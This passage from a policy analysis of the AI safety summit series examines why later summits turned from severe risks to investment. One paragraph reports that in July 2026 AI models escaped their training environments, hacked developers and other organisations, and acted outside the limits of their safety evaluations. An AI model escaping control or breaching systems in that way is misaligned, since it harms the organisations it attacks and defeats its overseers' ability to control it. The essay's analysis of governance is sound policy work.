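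Negotiators may still have kept the text weak because they hoped to attract many signatories. In that case, the number of signatories resulted from the host's choice more than it caused the weak text. France and India both wanted large events and chose broad subjects to suit them.

Chatham House recommended working out solutions in smaller expert or regional meetings and taking them to the big summits once they had support. Its examples included scientific panels, technical standards for safety and efforts to agree on "red lines" for risks such as bioterrorism. It also warned that small groups can reproduce the power inequalities that make global agreements difficult. A country may feel excluded if it first hears of a standard when others ask it to sign.

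### Economic competition

Competition for investment best explains why different hosts shifted the agenda in the same direction. Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, who attended all four summits, described Paris as the point where the series turned towards economic opportunity (Interpreting India, *From Bletchley Park to Delhi and What Comes Next*, 2026).

RUSI recorded that, in the weeks around the Paris summit, OpenAI announced a $500 billion data centre project called Stargate and the Bank of China proposed $137 billion for AI infrastructure. A host that spent the week warning about catastrophe would have competed for attention with governments and companies offering jobs and data centres. According to IAPS, France and India both used their summits to attract and advertise investment, and the infrastructure pledges announced in India came to more than $250 billion.

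AI may also automate the outsourced office work that employs many people in India's technology industry, and Chatham House thought the government was anxious to keep that industry resilient. Promoting Indian models and Indian uses of AI was a reasonable response to that worry, but it left less room on the agenda for whether the most advanced models were safe.

The main problem with this explanation is Britain, which also wanted AI companies and investment in 2023 but still held a summit about severe risks. Sunak's government seems to have believed that expertise in safety would itself attract them, and Campos and Touzet likewise thought Britain could use that expertise as a competitive advantage. So competition pushes a host away from safety only if the host has more to gain from building and selling AI than from testing it, and France and India had chosen to build and sell it.

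Competition explains why the commitments were weak better than it explains why the summit statements left out certain risks. A company could lose a lot of money if a rule delayed a new model, but almost none if a statement acknowledged that AI might help someone make a biological weapon. France and India could have kept such a sentence and still announced their investments. Diplomatic objections, above all from Washington, are a more likely reason they dropped it.

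### No shocking event before 2026

Guest argues that governments will not accept burdensome limits on AI until a "risk awareness moment", when something alarms their policy elites. No AI disaster occurred between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, so leaders may have lost interest in the danger.

The absence of an AI disaster cannot by itself explain the change, because none had occurred before the Bletchley summit either, and severe risks were the main subject there. It could explain why nothing interrupted the change once hosts had started it. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the risks feel urgent in 2023, but by 2025 many people used such systems every day without obvious catastrophe.

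The summer of 2026 is a better test. In July, a group of OpenAI models escaped from their training environment and hacked OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations in the same month. Google's Gemini and the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi-K3 also acted outside the limits of their safety evaluations. In September, the United States and China announced their incident channel.

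This partly supports Guest, because the channel addresses the kind of event that had just happened, although the presidents had agreed before the incidents to talk. But Guest's argument is about measures that require sacrifice, and the incidents did not lead the two countries to agree on any. Trump still wrote in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which does not suggest that he considered the danger more important than the race.

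The Geneva summit will be the first since those incidents. The Swiss announced its theme in August, before several of the incidents became public, and said their plan could accommodate new developments. If severe risks return to the main text in June 2027 under the same American administration, it would be good evidence that alarm matters more than who governs in Washington. In February, Chatham House warned that a crisis might arrive before governments had built anything to deal with it, and advised people who want better governance to prepare proposals in advance.

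### What the series set off

Defenders of the summits can argue for judging them by the work they started rather than by comparing their declarations. A two-day meeting cannot regulate AI, but it can commission work, set deadlines and give officials a reason to found institutions. On this view, the summits succeeded if that work and those institutions continued, even if leaders at later summits stopped mentioning them.

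Before Paris, the summits had an impressive record for such a new series. Dennis and colleagues thought the series might have saved years compared with the usual way of building institutions. They also considered it the only international forum on AI, apart from the UN, in which China saw itself as a founding member.

Velasco and colleagues described effects that do not appear in the summit declarations. They thought the summits had strengthened the position of safety teams inside AI companies, and that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models had built on the commitments. In November 2024, the British institute and GovAI also held a conference where companies gave detailed updates on their safety frameworks. Companies therefore reported on their Seoul commitments before the Paris summit, although the summit's programme had no session for this.

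Some of these witnesses have an interest in the answer. Bengio, who chairs the science report, co-wrote both Oxford memos, and GovAI co-hosted the conference. Because they are close to the summits, they are well informed about what happened in private but also more likely to think it mattered.

Dennis and colleagues set three goals for Paris in advance, which makes their judgement easier to check than most. They wanted a secure future for the series, senior representatives from the United States and China, and progress on earlier promises. France met the first two at least in form, since it announced India as the next host and both countries sent very senior politicians. It did little about the third. They had warned that maintaining earlier commitments might matter more than strengthening them, and by that standard Paris failed, even though the series continued.

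It is harder to tell what would have happened without any summits. The science report and the network of institutes can be traced to the summits because both began in summit texts, but similar bodies might have appeared later anyway.

The case is weaker for Britain's institute, which Britain could have founded without inviting other governments, and for the companies' safety frameworks, some of which existed before the promise to publish them. Comparing companies that signed at Seoul with non-signatories only partly solves this problem, because companies willing to publish a framework are also more willing to promise one.

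It is impossible to know what would have happened without the summits, because there is no similar world without them for comparison. The G7 or the UN might have taken up severe risks, or nobody might have. Officials and researchers who spent months preparing declarations could have spent that time on work that was either more or less useful.

The defence also needs a limit, or its supporters could credit the summits with every later development in AI safety. The summits should not get credit for the American–Chinese incident channel, for example, unless the officials involved describe a connection. Leaders at Seoul listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps their countries might take together, but China did not endorse that text, and the two governments set up their channel through trade talks.
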